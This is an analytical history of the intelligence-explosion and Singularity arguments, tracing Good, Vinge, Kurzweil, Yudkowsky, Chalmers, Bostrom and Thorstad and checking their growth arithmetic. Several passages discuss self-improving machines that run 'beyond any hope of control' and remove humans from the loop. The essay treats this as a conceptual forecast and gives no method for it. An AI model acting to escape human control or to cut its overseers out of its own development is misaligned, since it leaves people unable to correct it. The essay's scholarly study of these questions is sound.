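The first possibility is that Good gave Vinge the idea. This would explain why Vinge remembered the Meta-Golden Rule and why Good is listed among the people who shaped his outlook in the 1960s. It might also explain the overlap on chess and partnership, if Vinge had absorbed Good's suggestions and forgotten where they came from. It does not explain why Vinge had planned "Bookworm, Run!" by 1962, or why he spoke of discovering Good's paper. Vinge would also have to have forgotten the paper so thoroughly that its contents surprised him in 2003.

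If Vinge instead arrived at the idea independently and cited Good later, these difficulties disappear. He began with intelligence amplification, learned from Campbell that he could not write about superhuman minds, and named the problem in 1982. He then looked for forerunners and found that Good had described the runaway more clearly than he had. His 2005 notes still listed Good's paper under AI and "Bookworm, Run!" under intelligence amplification, as different routes to the Singularity. The overlap on chess needs no further explanation, because chess was a standard test for computers and Vinge had been thinking about human-computer teams since his first stories.

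The better explanation is that Vinge came to the idea independently, though most of the evidence is his own recollection, some of it from forty years after the events. This evidence does not rule out indirect influence. Vinge read widely as a boy, and Good's argument was available in a popular magazine by 1968 at the latest. He could have picked up parts of it from conversation or other writers without knowing it was Good's. A mention of Good in the commentary of 1987 or 1988 would show that Vinge knew of him before writing the essay, but not that Good had influenced a story planned in 1962.

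## How Kurzweil and later writers took up the argument

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea of the singularity to a mass readership with his 2005 bestseller, *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil, who had built an early reading machine for blind people, began charting the progress of technology so that he could time his inventions to the market. The book describes where those trends seemed to lead.

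### A curve in place of an explosion

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, defines the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life will be "irreversibly transformed". The definition does not mention machines that design machines or minds greater than human ones. Vinge had called superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity, and had set aside von Neumann's remark because it seemed to concern ordinary progress. Kurzweil instead built on the remark. He presents Ulam's paraphrase as von Neumann's own words and takes it to mean that progress is exponential, although Ulam describes accelerating progress without giving it a mathematical form.

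Kurzweil explains the acceleration by what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He states it most clearly in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), where he says that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes it easier to design the next. For example, engineers use one generation of computers to design the next. His 2005 book also describes a second effect. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in it, so the rate of growth itself rises.

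Kurzweil says that the power of information technologies doubles about every year, and that the rate at which people replace one basic technical approach with another doubles every decade. From the second rate he concludes that there will be about 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century, measured at the pace of the year 2000. One can get this figure by counting each decade at the pace it reaches by its end. The first decade is then worth 20 years, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240, which is about half of the century's total of 20,460.

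Kurzweil traces the curve back to the origin of life. He plots milestones such as the first cells, spoken language, printing and the personal computer, and shows that the gaps between them shrink steadily. To answer the charge that he picked convenient events, he combines fifteen lists by different compilers and gets much the same line. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because all the compilers lived in the present and were likely to remember more milestones from recent centuries than from remote ones. His data on the price of computing are much better evidence. They show a fairly steady exponential trend over many decades and several kinds of hardware, but they cover only computing, while the law as he states it in 2005 covers evolution in general.

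Good's explosion begins when somebody builds a particular machine, but Kurzweil's curve has no such starting point and no natural end. He writes of a "knee of the curve" where growth turns explosive, but where an exponential curve seems to bend depends on the scale of the graph. The curve also never reaches infinity, as he points out. He therefore has to choose a threshold to date the Singularity. In questions and answers about the book, he sets the date at 2045, when he expects the nonbiological intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. At one doubling a year, a threshold a thousand times lower would have given a date ten years earlier.

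### What Kurzweil says of Good and Vinge

Kurzweil quotes Good and Vinge at the start of a section in the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*. The passage from Vinge's 1993 essay ends with his warning of "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". Good's paragraph follows, and Kurzweil ends it with a full stop after the claim that the machine is the last invention people need ever make. He leaves out Good's condition that the machine be docile, an omission that Barrat complained of.

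Kurzweil then gives a short history of the idea. He credits von Neumann with the first reference to a singularity in human history. He says Good wrote in the 1960s of an "intelligence explosion" that would result from machines "designing their next generation without human intervention". He cites Vinge's 1983 *Omni* column, his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime* and his NASA paper. He also lists his own earlier books and Moravec's. But he does not say any of these writers gave him the idea. He describes his own awareness of the Singularity as "a progressive awakening" over decades of work with computers, and says he is not sure when it began.

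Kurzweil's website also republished Vinge's essay, under the title *What is the Singularity?* This is the longer version, with the Meta-Golden Rule and the prisoner's "helpful advice". Its quotation from Good includes the condition about docility, which the book cut, and is followed immediately by Vinge's objection that such a machine would not be humankind's tool.

### Where machines still redesign themselves

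Good's mechanism plays a smaller but necessary part in Kurzweil's account. One objection to endless acceleration is that change would eventually become too fast for people to follow, and so would have to slow down. Kurzweil replies that machines will take over the work and improve their own designs in a cycle that "unaided human intelligence will not be able to follow". Self-improvement here keeps an existing process going, whereas in Good's argument it starts a new one. In the questions and answers, however, Kurzweil says that the point at which unenhanced people can no longer keep up with this cycle "will mark the Singularity", which makes Good's mechanism nearly central again.

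Kurzweil thinks his curve predicts the redesign cycle. That is doubtful, because people with roughly the same brains produced the curve up to now, and there is no obvious reason for it to keep its shape when much faster minds take over. His own example suggests it would not. He imagines scientists a million times more intelligent and a million times faster than today's, who would make a century of progress in an hour. At that pace, the 20,000 years of progress he expects in the whole twenty-first century would take them 200 hours, or a little over eight days.

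The chapter closes with an imaginary conversation in which Kurzweil has Charles Darwin make Good's argument that a machine more intelligent than people should be able to design its own successor. Ned Ludd, the legendary machine-breaker, calls this "a precarious runaway phenomenon", and Darwin answers that evolution is basically the same thing. Kurzweil, speaking as himself, expects the resulting intelligence to have great respect for its biological heritage.

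Kurzweil is calm about controlling machines because he expects people to merge with them. Tiny robots in the blood vessels of the brain would add machine intelligence to human intelligence, and by the 2030s the machine part would predominate. Future machines, he writes, "will be human, even if they are not biological". This outcome owes more to Vinge's idea of intelligence amplification than to Good's idea of a separate machine, though Vinge had warned that amplified people might be dangerous too. In his 2005 talk, Vinge repeated a friend's concern that human brains carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" that a machine designed from scratch might lack, and said he thought the point was valid.

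Kurzweil's confidence also rests on how he expects people to build the machines. As AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* explains, his forecast depends both on faster hardware and on researchers learning the software of intelligence by working out how the brain does it. *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?*, a reply on his website, says that he "finesses" the problem of runaway AI in this way, since machines patterned on human brains would have human morals and values built in. That would follow only if the machines copied the brain closely. But as Kurzweil himself describes in 2024, the recent surge in AI came from training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Those networks borrow a general idea from the brain, but nobody copied them from it region by region, which largely removes this reason to expect them to inherit human values.

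Vinge distinguished the two kinds of Singularity by speed, and Good's argument is compatible with either. In a "soft takeoff" the transition takes years, and people may even disagree about when it began. Vinge put Kurzweil's book in this category. In a "hard takeoff" the transition takes perhaps less than 100 hours and comes without obvious warning, possibly as the climax of an arms race or as a side effect of an innocent experiment. Vinge was hopeful about a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one, which he considered plausible and perhaps likely.

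By 2024 Kurzweil had come to define the Singularity as the event in which people merge with AI and multiply the computing power of their brains millions of times. He keeps the date of 2045 and says that progress is on schedule. He reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did when his 2005 book came out. The 2024 book gives the doubling time as about sixteen months, whereas doubling every year for 18 years would have multiplied computing power per dollar by about 262,000.

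Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, returns to Good when it discusses AI learning to write its own software. Wink's reading notes on the book list Good and his "intelligence explosion" there, next to "foom", AI researchers' joking word for a sudden takeoff. *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, a review in The New Republic, quotes Kurzweil's claim that "cutting humans out of the loop" of AI development will bring stunning rates of progress. It also says that Good foresaw an intelligence explosion which Kurzweil "would later name the Singularity". But Vinge had used the name in print 22 years before Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, and he meant more by it than the explosion.

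### Three ideas under one word

Eliezer Yudkowsky had returned to Good's mechanism well before Kurzweil's bestseller. In *Staring into the Singularity* (1996), he started from the familiar observation that computing speed doubles every two years, and asked what happens once AIs running on those computers do the research. If every doubling requires the same amount of design work, two years of the researchers' own time, then each takes half as long by the calendar as the one before. Kurzweil's trend is measured in calendar time rather than thinking time, but the two trends are indistinguishable as long as people do the thinking.

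In *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), Yudkowsky complained that people were using the word "singularity" for different claims. According to a summary on LessWrong, an online forum he founded, he divided these claims into three schools. The school of accelerating change, which he associated with Kurzweil, holds that technology advances exponentially while people expect it to advance in a straight line. The event horizon school, which he associated with Vinge, holds that nobody can foresee a world with minds greater than human ones. He associated the third school, the intelligence explosion, with Good.

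Yudkowsky argued that the modest versions of these claims can all be true together, but that the strong versions conflict. Anyone who extends today's hardware trend past the arrival of superhuman AI to describe the year 2099 contradicts both of the other schools, because Vinge's view implies that nobody can make such a forecast and Good's implies that progress will have outpaced the old trend by then. Kurzweil makes such forecasts. He acknowledges that it is hard to see past the Singularity, but believes that people can still say meaningful things about what lies beyond it.

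The division works better for claims than for people, because Vinge and Kurzweil each draw on more than one of the claims. Vinge quoted Good because he thought runaway machine intelligence would make the future unknowable, and Kurzweil relies on machines redesigning themselves to keep his curve rising. Still, the division shows that evidence for one claim need not support another. A century of cheaper computing supports Kurzweil's trend but does not show whether a machine that designs machines would set off an intelligence explosion.

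### Chalmers's premises

David Chalmers gave Good's paragraph the form of a philosophical argument in his 2010 paper. He writes "AI" for a machine of at least human intelligence and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is a machine as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. In outline, the argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
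3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" within decades, so Chalmers commits himself to far less than Vinge or Kurzweil. He also adds the condition "absent defeaters" to every line. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest. The reluctant machine in Good's science-fiction story would be an example of the last.

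The second premise fills a gap that Good had covered with his guess about double the cost. Chalmers argues that people will probably build AI by an extendible method, one they can improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction is not obviously extendible. This is a better answer than Good's to Bowden's joke about the usual method of making brains, because a machine of average ability could be worth building if its makers could then improve the method.

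The third premise matters most because it contains the intelligence explosion. Good had simply written that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Chalmers defends the premise by supposing that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10% more intelligent than its designers can in turn design one 10% more intelligent than itself, enough repetitions will lead to AI++. If the gains shrink quickly enough, the series stalls. Chalmers acknowledges that denying this proportionality is perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument.

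Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, quoted Good's paragraph in *Superintelligence* (2014) and gave the name "recalcitrance" to a quantity missing from the argument, a system's resistance to improvement. He treats the speed of a takeoff as the effort that goes into improving the system divided by its recalcitrance, so an explosion depends on effort growing faster than recalcitrance.

### Thorstad's objection

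The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that recalcitrance will probably rise fast enough to prevent an intelligence explosion, because researchers find the easy improvements first and later ones take more effort. His main example comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took about 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Thorstad thinks that a claim as dramatic as Good's needs strong evidence, and that its defenders have not supplied it.

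The same figures can support the opposite conclusion. Chip density doubled about 21 times in that period, so an 18-fold rise in effort means that each doubling took only about 15% more work than the last. If machines did the research and each doubling made them twice as fast, each design would take about 57% as long as the one before. If the first took two years, the infinite series of designs would be finished in under five. On these assumptions, ideas get harder to find, but too slowly to prevent an explosion. In human research the extra work required hiring more people, whereas in Good's loop each improvement also adds to the supply of research.

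This reply is strong against the claim that improvements grow harder to find, taken by itself, but it relies on two assumptions that Thorstad disputes. The first is that research needs only thought. He points to bottlenecks, such as experiments and manufacturing, which hold up the whole process however fast the other parts become. The second is that doubling the computing power makes a machine twice as good at research. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have brought only roughly steady gains in performance. Vinge made much the same claim about software in a half-joking law of 2003. These two objections are stronger than the one about improvements growing harder to find, though it is unclear how a steady gain in chess rating translates into an ability to design machines.

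### Recent uses of the argument

Good's paragraph remains a standard starting point for people who expect AI to automate its own development. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, opened the superintelligence chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) with it, and argued there that automated researchers could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse took Good's phrase for the title of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which is mainly about what would follow such an explosion. They thought it could bring a century's worth of technological progress within a decade, an acceleration similar to the one Kurzweil described.

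Both forecasts amount to research going about ten times as fast, which partial automation would not easily achieve. If machines did half of all research instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only twice as fast. For a tenfold speedup, machines would have to do nine-tenths of the work instantly. Whether the pace then kept rising would depend on how much harder each new generation of machines was to improve than the last.
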